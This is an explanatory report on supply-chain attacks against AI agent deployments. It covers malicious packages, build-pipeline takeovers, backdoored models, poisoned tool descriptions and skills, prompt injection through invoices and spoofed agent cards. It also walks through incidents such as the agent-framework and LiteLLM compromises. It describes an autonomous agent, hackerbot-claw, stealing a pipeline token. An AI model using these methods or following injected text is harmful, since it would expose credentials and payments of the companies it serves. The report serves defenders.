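# Supply-chain and infrastructure attacks on AI agent deployments

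## What an AI agent deployment is made of, and where it can be attacked

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. At each step, the model chooses an action based on its input and the results of earlier actions. These actions have effects outside the program, such as sending an email, changing a database or running code. The company operating the agent has usually written only a small part of it. The model comes from an AI developer, most of the code from open-source projects, and the tools from various publishers. An *agent deployment* is the agent and everything it runs on: model, code, tools, servers, credentials and links to other agents.

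A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victim through a component or supplier that the victim already trusts. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, defines the term more narrowly, as an attacker infiltrating a software vendor's network and planting malicious code in the product before the vendor sends it out. The wider definition is needed for agents because much of what they run on, such as a volunteer's package, a page of instructions or another company's agent, has no vendor in the usual sense.

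### From download to daily use

A wholesaler, for example, might want an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent would read a mailbox, match each invoice with an order, ask the carrier whether the goods arrived, and prepare the payment.

The developers begin by downloading an agent framework from a *registry*, a public store of packages, models or skills. PyPI and npm are registries for software packages, and Hugging Face is one for models. The framework needs other packages to run, and those packages need others in turn. Each of these is a *dependency*. One command can fetch dozens of packages that nobody at the wholesaler chose or read. The wholesaler is then trusting all their authors on the basis of a name, a version number and the fact that somebody with access to the right account uploaded the file. A malicious package can do harm before the agent even starts. *SoK* (Yang, Yang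 and colleagues, 2026) points out that common package managers let a package run its own code during installation. *Pinning* fixes a dependency to one exact version, or to the hash (a digital fingerprint) of one exact file. It protects against a later swap, but not against a file that was already malicious when the developers pinned it. Attackers have already used packages to get into agent libraries.

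The wholesaler's own code and the downloaded packages then go through a *release pipeline*, the automated system that builds, tests, signs and publishes software (also called CI/CD). The pipeline needs *tokens*, digital credentials that let whoever holds them act as their owner, so a thief with a publishing token can publish software in the owner's name. At this step the wholesaler trusts that the finished program matches the source code its developers reviewed. The evidence is a signature, sometimes with a *provenance attestation*, a signed record of where and how the program was built. The pipeline normally produces both, so an intruder who controls it may get them without extra work.

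The next component is the model, which the wholesaler can pay a provider to run or can run on its own machines by downloading the weights, the numbers that training produces. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides a deployment into seven layers and lists the trust assumptions at each one. At the bottom layer, the assumption is "implicit trust" in the weights and the safety training. A buyer can judge a model by its publisher's name, test results and perhaps a file hash. Tests are poor evidence against a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger. Chu notes that a trigger may fire after thousands of sessions, or never during evaluation. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the weights or by *data poisoning*, which means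 adding training examples that teach the model what the attacker wants.

Agents often send requests to the model through a *gateway*, a server that forwards them to model providers. Companies use gateways to manage many models and their costs in one place. To do this, a gateway typically holds the keys to the providers' services and handles prompts and replies in readable form. The agent connects to the gateway over an encrypted connection, using an address in a configuration file. This connection is decent evidence that the agent has reached the right server, but it doesn't show whether the server passes on the model's answers unchanged.

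An agent needs tools to act. The Model Context Protocol (*MCP*) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and a *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually over MCP. The wholesaler might attach one for its mailbox, one for its accounts and one for its bank. The MCP specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution and requires the user's consent before any tool runs. It adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application must do so. A tool server also supplies the descriptions that the model uses to work out what each tool does. Some tools carry labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that these labels are hints, which an application must distrust unless it trusts the server. A tool without labels is treated as destructive by default, but a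 hostile server can label a destructive tool "read-only".

The developers may also install a *skill*, a downloadable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a skill usually consists of a main text file named SKILL.md, along with scripts, configuration and a list of further dependencies, and is distributed much like a browser extension. Its author can poison it before publication or through a later update. It can also request far more permissions than its purpose requires. The text file can be harmful as well as the scripts, since the model reads it as trusted context.

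Finally, the agent asks the carrier's agent about a delivery. *A2A*, short for Agent2Agent, is a standard that lets agents find each other and delegate tasks. Google launched it in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard, an agent publishes an *agent card*, a structured file describing what it can do and how to reach it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that agents use MCP to work with tools and A2A to delegate work to other agents. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the wholesaler sees a card, a task number and the task's states, but not the carrier's model, tools or memory.

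*Card Signing*, from the agent framework AG2, explains that a client fetches the agent card before any trust exists and has no other source of truth about the remote agent. An attacker who swaps the card can therefore send the wholesaler's requests to a different machine or drop the login requirement. A cryptographic signature on the card would expose the swap if the carrier signs the card and the wholesaler checks the signature. Both steps are optional in AG2, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists signatures and security schemes among the optional fields of the standard itself.

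*AgentFlow* (2026) argues that a bill of materials for an agent should also record how its parts are related: which agent can call which tool, which tool reaches which resource, and which safeguards protect the high-impact actions. These relations matter to an attacker, and a plain inventory would miss them. In the wholesaler's deployment, for example, a package that formats dates would look harmless in an inventory, but it runs next to the connection to the bank.

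### Attacking the agent, and attacking what it runs on

Suppose a fraudster emails the wholesaler an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay into a different account. This is *prompt injection*, where an agent follows instructions in text it was given as data. The attack is in the text the agent reads, where a filter could in principle find it. The fraudster has not broken into or altered any package, server or model.

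If the invoice is genuine but the fraudster has taken over the package that extracts text from PDF files, the package can change the account number before the text reaches the model. It can also leave the invoice alone and copy the bank token to a server abroad, so that nothing suspicious ever reaches the model. An *agent-level defence*, a protection that works on the model or on its inputs and outputs, has little to act on here.

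*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting two attacks that arrive in the same file separately if one depends on the model following text and the other on code running. It reviews 98 sources and extracts 284 distinct attacks on agents, assigning 57 to prompt injection, 51 to skills and other supply-chain components, and 70, the largest group, to tools and MCP. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not which attacks criminals use most.

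That largest group also includes borderline cases. A poisoned tool description is text that the model follows, like the hidden line in the invoice, but it arrives through a component that the company connected on purpose. Classifying such cases takes judgement. Before the team reconciled its records, two coders had agreed on the main class for 79 percent of the 159 attacks they could compare. For a defender, it is probably more useful to classify these cases by how the text got in. If it came with something the company installed, connected or delegated work to, the company had a supplier to vet, and the case belongs with supply-chain attacks.

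### The attacker's possible positions

Chu's threat model has one attacker position for outsiders who can only plant content, one for users with limited legitimate access, and one for anyone who can compromise upstream components such as models, tools and frameworks. The upstream position is too broad for planning a defence, because a package author and a server operator control different things. The table splits that position and adds the peer agent, which Chu treats as a separate actor.

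| Position | What the attacker controls | What the company takes on trust | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package author (likewise the author of a skill or tool server) | The contents of a component that the company installs or connects | The component does what its description promises and nothing more | A name, a version number, a publisher's account |
| Pipeline | The system that turns source code into a release, with its tokens | The release matches the reviewed source code | A signature or provenance attestation, often from the same pipeline |
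| Model source | The weights or the training data | The model has no hidden behaviour | The publisher's name, a file hash, test results |
| Host | The machine that runs the agent or the model, or the gateway between them | Nobody misuses or alters what passes through | An encrypted connection to a known address |
| Peer agent | An agent that receives delegated work, or the card that describes it | The agent is the one it claims to be and reports honestly | An agent card, signed or unsigned |

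An attacker can take over one of these roles, for example by stealing an author's token. An attacker in one role can also gain another, as when a malicious package runs inside a pipeline and steals the tokens there. Chu's survey gives the supply-chain actor no trust in its list of actors, but its list of layers records that deployments treat installed tools, packages and models as benign.

### SolarWinds, the model from before agents

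The best-known attack from the pipeline position was on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, were in the company's network as early as January 2019. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical account by a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes the tool they left on a build server. The tool checked every second whether a build of Orion was under way. When it found one, it replaced a source file with a version that contained a backdoor (in the older sense of a hidden way in for an intruder), then restored the original after the build finished. Developers who reread their source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong. According to GAO, customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June 2020, and the malicious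 file lay dormant for about two weeks after installation. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received it and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100, chosen for their intelligence value. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. A security firm first found evidence of the campaign in November 2020. The updates came from the genuine supplier through its genuine update channel, so a check on where the software came from would have passed. Truong-Le and colleagues make the same point about agent components, that provenance does not establish that a signed artifact is benign.

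### What agents add

Orion was worth attacking because it monitored whole networks. An office agent can become a similarly valuable target with much less setup. The wholesaler's agent holds tokens for the mailbox, the accounts and the bank, plus a key for the model provider. Unless the developers isolate the agent's parts, any package loaded into the same process can read all of these credentials. Yang and colleagues observe that operators often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks do not fail halfway. If a credential is not tied to the task at hand, an attacker may not need to steal it, because steering the agent into using it is enough.

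Agents also choose components while they run. The February 2026 systematization by Yang and colleagues centres on this, distinguishing a static supply chain from a dynamic one. Static, build-time dependencies are the libraries and binaries that developers declare and the build system fetches before deployment. In principle, every one can be listed, scanned and verified. Dynamic, run-time dependencies are the documents, data, interfaces and tools that the agent picks up while working. Nobody can list them all in advance, because the agent's reasoning selects them.

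In their example, an AI travel agent has to book a flight to Berlin and a hotel near a conference. While searching the web for hotels, it finds a blog post claiming that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an online interface and recommending a Python library for it. The agent downloads the library and runs it. The blog's publisher has now become a supplier to the company, although nobody there had heard of the blog or the library when the agent went into service.

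Attackers can prepare for such choices. Language models sometimes invent package names, and they repeat the same ones often enough for an attacker to register a likely name in advance. A publisher can also word a tool's description so that it matches common requests better than the legitimate tool's does. An agent's supply chain can also loop back on itself, unlike the older kind, which runs only from supplier to customer. For example, an agent that writes to a shared wiki may later read its own output, or another agent's, as new information.

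The contrast between build time and run time is slightly overstated. A project that does not pin its dependencies gets whatever the registry offers on the day of the build, although Yang and colleagues write as if an ordinary program's dependencies always resolve to a specific file before deployment. The travel agent's library is also a conventional malicious package, just installed later than usual. The main change is in who chooses the dependency and when. A developer can ask a colleague before adding a library, while an agent chooses in the middle of a task, often with no one watching.

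Plain text can also be used to attack an agent, because whatever enters the model's context can direct its next action. Yang and colleagues write that "context *is* code". The comparison is imperfect, since a processor executes every instruction it receives and a model may ignore a sentence. In the review by Truong-Le and colleagues, the most common pairing of entry point and trigger, with 33 attacks, was a malicious tool description or schema that took effect when the agent selected or called the tool. A scanner that examines only executable code would miss such a description.

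Yang and colleagues limit their framework to attackers who publish things for agents to find and do not compromise model weights, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or hosting infrastructure. This assumption shows how little access an attack can require, but it excludes attacks on the model source and the host, and the framework covers little of the pipeline. The paper departs from the assumption in one place, where it cites the BadAgent experiment as evidence for backdoors hidden in tools. As Truong-Le and colleagues describe it, that experiment planted its backdoor by fine-tuning the model. The framework also excludes attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where the intruders worked for months inside the supplier's own infrastructure.

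## Malicious software packages

The package author's position is the easiest of the five for an attacker to reach. Anyone can open an account on PyPI or npm and publish a package. To use an established package instead, an attacker needs only the access token of someone who publishes it. The normal installation process then delivers the attacker's code to the machines that install the package.

### How a package gets onto a machine

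Developers list the packages they need by name, usually with a condition on the version. For example, "agent-framework>=1.26" accepts version 1.26 and anything later. The installer normally takes the newest version in the registry that fits. Developers like these *version ranges* because they bring in bug fixes without extra work, but a malicious release arrives the same way. If the wholesaler had built its invoice agent with the condition above on the morning of 17 November 2026, it would have received a clean copy of Microsoft's agent framework. The same build at nine that evening (UTC), with no change to the wholesaler's code, would have fetched a program that steals credentials.

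The packages on the wholesaler's list also set version ranges for their own dependencies, and the installer looks for a set of versions that satisfies every condition. Even if the wholesaler fixes its ten direct dependencies to exact versions, the *indirect dependencies* can still change between builds. A *lockfile* prevents this by recording the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, which stays the same until somebody updates the file. Many teams leave the updating to a bot that proposes each new version as a code change. *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), the company's statement on the November attack, lists merging such an automated update among the ways customers may have received the malicious code. The other ways it lists are installing, upgrading or building without a pin or lockfile.

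### When the code runs

An npm package can carry scripts that run during installation, so a malicious package can steal a developer's credentials before they write any code that uses it. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, describes an October 2026 case in which version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's development kit delivered a worm through a "preinstall" script.

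Python packages come in two formats. Installing a *source distribution* can run code from the package, because the installer may have to build it first. A *wheel* is already built, so the installer only unpacks it. Code in a wheel normally runs only when a program imports the package (loads it for use). Malicious code in a wheel may therefore never run, because many installed packages serve features that nobody on that machine uses.

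When Python starts, it reads any file ending in .pth in the folder of installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for modules, as Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) explains, but they can also make it run code. A package that adds such a file can therefore run its code every time Python starts in that environment, whatever program the user is running. This technique was already in use on PyPI before the November attack. SC Media, a security news site, described an npm worm that prepared .pth-based malware for PyPI whenever it found the credentials to publish there.

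### Stolen tokens, lookalike names and invented names

An attacker with a stolen publishing token can release a new version of a package, which existing users will receive at their next fresh build if their version range accepts it. Malicious packages often search for publishing tokens, and self-spreading package worms use the tokens they find to infect other packages.

An attacker without a token can try *typosquatting*, which means publishing a package under a name that resembles a popular one, for instance with an added "s" or two letters swapped. This requires no break-in, but the package reaches only people or programs that get the name wrong. GitGuardian, a security firm, listed four further attacks on npm and PyPI between early June and 14 July 2026. Two were campaigns that used lookalike names and stole credentials, and one began with a token stolen from a release pipeline.

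Coding models are another source of wrong package names because they sometimes invent them, as Yang and colleagues warn. Normally, installing an invented package fails, which reveals the mistake. An attacker can prevent that by asking popular models common programming questions, noting the package names in the answers, and registering any that are still available. The next time a model gives the same answer, the installation succeeds. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

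Typosquatting filters compare new package names with those of popular packages, so they may miss an invented name that resembles none of them. Checking that the package exists does not help once the attacker has registered it. An agent that can run commands can also install the package before a person has a chance to question why it is only a few days old. Both attacks described below, however, used the actual names of existing packages.

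### The agent-framework compromise

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building and coordinating agents. Its Python package, agent-framework, is a *meta-package*, which contains little code of its own and exists mainly to install other packages. Microsoft published version 1.26.0 on 12 November 2026, and the attack came five days later. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, that version 1.26.2 followed at about 21:08, and that neither was available by about 21:30. *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, from the security firm Aikido, puts the end at roughly 21:20, which means the malicious releases were available for about 45 minutes rather than 55.

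Both versions installed a .pth file. In 1.26.1, the file's single line loaded a module that started the credential stealer. The stealer then detached from the program that had launched it and ran in the background. Its file and function names imitated telemetry, the routine usage reporting built into many toolkits. The malicious release still depended on Microsoft's clean core package, so an agent built on it would presumably have worked as usual.

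A build job could trigger the theft by installing the package and then starting Python for an unrelated test, even if no agent ran and no program imported agent-framework. Aikido considers build pipelines the worst affected because the stealer ran with whatever access the job had. Pipelines also tend to install packages afresh, so they are more likely than a developer's laptop to pick up a version released twenty minutes earlier.

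The stealer concentrated on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and on Azure DevOps, its service for building and releasing software. Read lists what it collected:

- Environment variables, the named settings in which programs commonly receive their keys. It looked for names containing words such as "token", "secret" and "password", and for names pointing to particular services, among them OpenAI and Hugging Face.
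- The same kind of settings from other running programs, up to 300 of them.
- Up to 60 credential files, including those for Azure's command-line tool, Git, package registries and Hugging Face.
- Fresh tokens for twelve Azure services. A machine on Azure can request such tokens from an internal address without storing a password, and the stealer made the same request. The twelve included the service that stores a company's other secrets, as well as Azure's AI services.

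The stealer read other programs' settings, so running the agent in a separate process was not enough to protect its keys. Even if the wholesaler had run its invoice agent in a separate process from an infected reporting script on the same server, the script could still have stolen the agent's bank token if the operating system let it read the agent's settings.

Version 1.26.2 sent stolen data to the same address but started differently. The attacker restored the file that had launched the stealer in 1.26.1 to its clean state and put the malicious code in a new module outside the package's own folder, with a new .pth file to load it. Anyone searching only for the file names from the first version would have missed the second. The limit on credential files rose from 60 to 80, and the stealer began to look in places specific to GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, where it also requested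 identity tokens. A build job can use such a token to prove which workflow it belongs to, and if the company has set Azure to trust that workflow, Azure exchanges the token for access. Companies use this arrangement to avoid storing long-lived passwords in their pipelines. It gave no protection here because the malware ran inside the trusted job and could request the token itself.

### Signs of an upload outside the normal process

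Read found several differences from a normal Microsoft release. The project's GitHub repository had no tag or release for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source distribution together, along with a core package of the same version number. Version 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still depended on core version 1.26.0. These differences suggest that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

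A direct upload requires permission to publish, and a stolen token is the obvious explanation. Earlier in 2026, an attacker had compromised another Microsoft Python package, durabletask, after stealing its PyPI token, though Read had not linked the two incidents. Even if the attacker used a stolen token here, the evidence on PyPI does not show where it came from. It could have been taken from an employee's machine or from the release pipeline.

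Microsoft's statement of 25 November does not include a cause. In it, Taylor writes that the two versions reached PyPI "without authorization" and confirms that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the repository. Microsoft had nevertheless taken the repository offline, and Taylor writes that it would stay offline until the company could be confident that restoring it was safe. Microsoft may not yet have ruled out an intruder with access to the repository or its pipeline, though taking the repository offline may simply be standard practice after an incident. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique still cited the same statement for Microsoft's position.

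### Estimating the exposure

Read puts the package at about 41,000 downloads a week. A week has 168 hours, so the average is about 244 downloads an hour, and a 55-minute window gives

244 × 55/60 ≈ 224,

or roughly 220 downloads. Aikido's figures of about 190,000 downloads a month and a 45-minute window lead to a similar result, about 200.

The average may be too low because the attack happened on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when more developers are at work than at most hours of the week. It may also be too high, because the weekly figure covers every version of the package. Anyone who had pinned 1.26.0 or an older version added to the 41,000 but could not have received the malicious code. The number of downloads also differs from the number of machines affected. Security scanners download new releases to inspect them, and a company's internal mirror may download a package once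 and pass it on to a hundred computers.

The other number is a count of the requests that reached the attacker, who collected the stolen data through a free public service that records whatever is sent to a temporary web address. Read confirmed that the address captured at most 50 requests and was on the free tier, which accepts up to 100 requests and expires after seven days. Each request was one successful run of the stealer. The service recorded nothing if Python never started after the download, or if a firewall blocked the connection, since the stealer did not retry after a failure. However, one infected laptop could send a new request each time Python started.

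The 220 is therefore an estimate of copies distributed. The 50, an upper limit on deliveries of stolen data, is the better guide to the damage. If the address captured 50 requests, the stolen data came from at most 50 environments, and from fewer if any of them reported twice. Read's post is dated the day of the attack, so the count may have grown afterwards as infected machines restarted Python, but the service's limit would have stopped it at 100. A paid account or the attacker's own server would have had no such limit.

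Neither number is a count of credentials or later break-ins. A single request from a build machine could contain the keys to a cloud account, a source code repository and a package registry. The danger continued after the versions disappeared from PyPI, because copies survived in container images, caches and internal mirrors. Taylor tells anyone who installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could reach and rebuild from a clean image.

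### The MemOS packages

The agent-framework stealer would have worked just as well in a package unrelated to agents, but an attack eight weeks earlier made use of what its host package did for an agent. MemOS, an open-source framework from MemTensor, gives language models and agents a memory that lasts beyond one conversation. In *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis from the security firm Socket dated 23 September 2026, Zanki (2026) reported that attackers had compromised two of the framework's packages, a plugin on npm and MemoryOS on PyPI. Both dropped programs that stole developers' secrets on several operating systems.

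The plugin connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program for running agents. It fetches memories that seem relevant before the agent processes a prompt and stores new ones after the run. According to the security firm StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), the malicious versions launched a hidden program when OpenClaw's central process, the agent gateway, started, and again at every memory recall. At each recall they also passed that program the text of the user's prompt. The PyPI package was more conventional and started the malware when an application imported it.

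Launching the malware at recall gives the attacker access to the prompts and also helps the malware avoid detection. A scanner that looks for installation scripts would find none. A test that installs the plugin in an isolated environment and monitors it for suspicious behaviour would detect nothing unless it also ran an agent. Ordinary plugin code starts the malware before the model receives the prompt, so the model plays no part in the launch.

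It is less clear what the malware did with the prompts. According to The Hacker News, Socket's list of targets consists of many kinds of credentials, including keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for GitHub, npm, PyPI and Hugging Face. The attacker may have wanted the prompts because users sometimes paste passwords into them. The fact that the malware received the prompts does not show that it also sent whole conversations abroad.

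林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, a Taiwanese news report compiled from foreign coverage, reports that the malicious versions appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September. The malicious npm versions were 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25, with clean versions in between. 林 thinks the versions alternated because the attacker was testing improvements, but MemTensor may instead have been publishing clean replacements while the attacker still had access. When The Hacker News reported on the attack later that day, PyPI had quarantined its package, but the malicious npm versions were still available.

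The security firm SafeDep, also quoted by The Hacker News, found that the attacker obtained permission to publish by pushing changes to MemTensor's repositories that extracted the npm and PyPI tokens from the automated release process. 林 adds that the changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account. A user looking only at the registry would have seen new versions from the usual publisher.

The malware, which researchers named sckit, also had the means to spread. SafeDep found templates for installing it in npm packages, Python packages and GitHub build workflows, and 林 mentions a function for publishing infected packages recursively. With stolen publishing tokens, sckit could use these to spread from one maintainer's packages to another's. It also accepted signed tasks from the attacker's server, so the attacker may have intended to start the spread on command. On 23 September, The Hacker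 News could not tell whether the compromise had affected any packages besides MemTensor's. Three days later, 林 reported that nobody had observed any spread downstream. That was an early assessment, since a stolen publishing token can remain usable until it expires or its owner revokes it.

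## Takeover of the build and release pipeline

The attacker in the MemTensor case stole publishing tokens from an automated release process. An attacker who controls such a process can also publish malware without stealing the tokens, by having the pipeline build, sign and publish it as an official release. This happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that many companies run between their agents and the model providers. Seven months earlier, attackers had published malicious LiteLLM packages by a different route that began in another company's pipeline.

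### What a release pipeline holds

When a programmer at the wholesaler fixes a bug in the invoice agent, they record the change to the source code as a *commit* in the project's *repository*. A build server fetches the code, installs the dependencies, builds the program and runs the tests. If the tests pass and, in careful projects, a colleague approves, the server signs the program and uploads it to a registry.

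The instructions for these steps are in text files called *workflows*, which projects normally keep in the same repository as the code. So anyone who can write to the repository can often change what the build server does. Adding a workflow on a *branch* may be enough, since nobody has to review this side copy of the code until its author wants to merge it.

The build server needs to read the source code, including private code. It needs secrets, such as the keys to a cloud account used for testing, and it needs a way to sign the finished program and permission to publish it. Any code that runs in a build job, including dependencies, test tools and security scanners, can usually read the secrets given to that job.

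An attacker who controls the pipeline can publish from the expected account, in the usual formats and with a genuine signature, avoiding most of the irregularities of the agent-framework releases. The malware also reaches every channel the project uses. LiteLLM publishes to PyPI and distributes *container images*, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Many companies run their gateway from an image, so malware uploaded only to PyPI would not reach them.

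### LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the maintainers' own account, traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was committed to a public repository. The key gave access to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running agents that propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

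The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes, and the platform held one that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. A token with narrow rights, issued to a separate machine account, would have been enough. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token, which gave access to every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker also avoided the extra identity check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes.

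The attacker thus entered the pipeline through an agent deployment, although Wang's account does not describe the attacker manipulating an agent or its model. The attacker needed only the credential that the agents used.

The attacker then used the build system to collect more credentials. Commits on branches of internal repositories started workflows that sent out whatever secrets the build jobs could read. These included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker used other stolen tokens to enter several internal systems and mainly looked there for keys to model providers. Zanki (2026) reported in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* that such workflows ran 11 days before the malicious release. Those runs were also on 10 October, so the attacker apparently got from the agent platform into the build system within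 a day.

LiteLLM publishes its releases through a separate repository, the releaser. The attacker proposed a change that would make the releaser fetch the package from a malicious repository, but could not get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the releaser's restrictions and pushed the change directly. Wang calls this the noisier approach because such changes stand out in the audit log.

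The release still needed approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish releases and bug fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

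A two-person approval rule can check only that two accounts approved. The office device requirement would have been harder to get past, though Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove it too. Wang believes the attacker used separate identities to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit log. But the log already contained entries from the releaser change, and they did not lead anyone to stop the release in time.

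Version 1.107.0 went out at around 11:40 UTC on 21 October, before five in the morning in California. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had frozen the PyPI release by 13:23, about an hour and three quarters after it went out. The container images stayed up until 14:20, for about two hours and forty minutes in all, because the team first had to wake the people with access to that registry. While the images were up, the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images, according to the German news report *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company whose server fetched the "latest" image at every restart could have received the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade.

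In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, an analysis for SafeDep, Singh (2026) found that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. It stole cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model-provider keys in the gateway's database. It also left a hidden program that checked every hour for new code to download and run.

Singh also compared the package with LiteLLM's public source code. No public commit contained the malware. A release normally has a *tag*, a label on the commit it was built from. This release's tag pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0, but the package matched a later commit, apart from five edited files and one added folder. Four of the edits also occur in clean releases. The fifth was a single line telling the build tool to include the added folder, which held the malware. The source distribution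 omitted that folder, so anyone inspecting that distribution could have seen the line but not the malware.

Reviewing LiteLLM's public repository would not have exposed this attack, just as rereading the source code did not help at SolarWinds. Comparing the package with its tag would have shown that something was wrong, but checking the signature would not, because LiteLLM confirms that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The project had begun signing its container images only after the attack in March.

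### LiteLLM in March, reached through a security scanner

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their pipelines, where it may have access to their secrets. The security firm SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the March attack to a token stolen from Trivy's own pipeline in late February. An autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole the token by exploiting a workflow that ran with the project's own permissions when an outsider proposed a change.

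Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but some of the old ones still worked. Mondoo, another security firm, explains that the delay was dangerous because an intruder with one valid old token may be able to read the new secrets as the company adds them, and so still hold working credentials after the replacement is finished.

On 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's component for GitHub workflows, an attack Microsoft (2026) also documents. Anyone with sufficient rights to a repository can move a tag to another commit. A pipeline that requested one of these versions by its tag would have run the attacker's code at its next build, without any change to its own configuration. Four minutes after redirecting the tags, the group published a malicious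 version of Trivy itself.

LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version. The malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and stole credentials once an application imported LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with a .pth file, which made the malware run every time Python started. SOCRadar lists several agent frameworks, including CrewAI and OpenHands, that could install LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A company could therefore have received the malware without knowing that it used LiteLLM.

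Accounts differ on how the packages reached PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker apparently bypassed the official workflows and uploaded the packages directly. The security firm CloudSEK, quoted by Open Source For You, says the compromise moved from Trivy to LiteLLM's build system and then into the release. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. This explanation is consistent with a direct upload, and the token would have leaked from the build system. It is also consistent with LiteLLM's official container image being clean, unlike in October.

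After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's *Trusted Publishers*. The registry now gives an approved workflow a short-lived token, so the project stores no permanent token that an attacker could steal. The October attacker published through the official pipeline, which works with either kind of token. Wang does not say that Trusted Publishers prompted this choice, but it had presumably closed off the easier route of stealing a permanent token.

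The March attackers also used a stolen maintainer account to silence the disclosure of the attack, deface repositories and expose 70 private ones within minutes, according to *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Proulx's (2026) investigation for Boost Security. Users often warn one another on a project's GitHub pages about a bad release, and an account with enough rights can close or delete those warnings.

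An error by the attackers helped reveal the attack. According to SOCRadar, the malware started so many processes that it overloaded machines, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM.

### How long the March packages were available

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most later coverage repeats this figure. PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The two figures can be compared using the download figures.

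PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,740 a minute at the midpoint. The normal traffic for all versions together would then be

1,740 × 40 ≈ 70,000 in 40 minutes, and

1,740 × 152 ≈ 264,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The malicious downloads alone exceed the first number. Traffic on a Tuesday may well be above the weekly average, but the shorter window would require about 1.7 times the average even if every installation fetched a malicious version. The malicious downloads make up 45 percent of the second number, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations were unpinned and fetched the newest version. The longer window therefore fits the downloads much better, although neither organisation explains the discrepancy.

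### What "reconstructed exposure" means

In August 2026, CloudSEK estimated that the campaign had affected more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* quotes the firm's warning that these numbers "describe reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every organisation or stole every credential.

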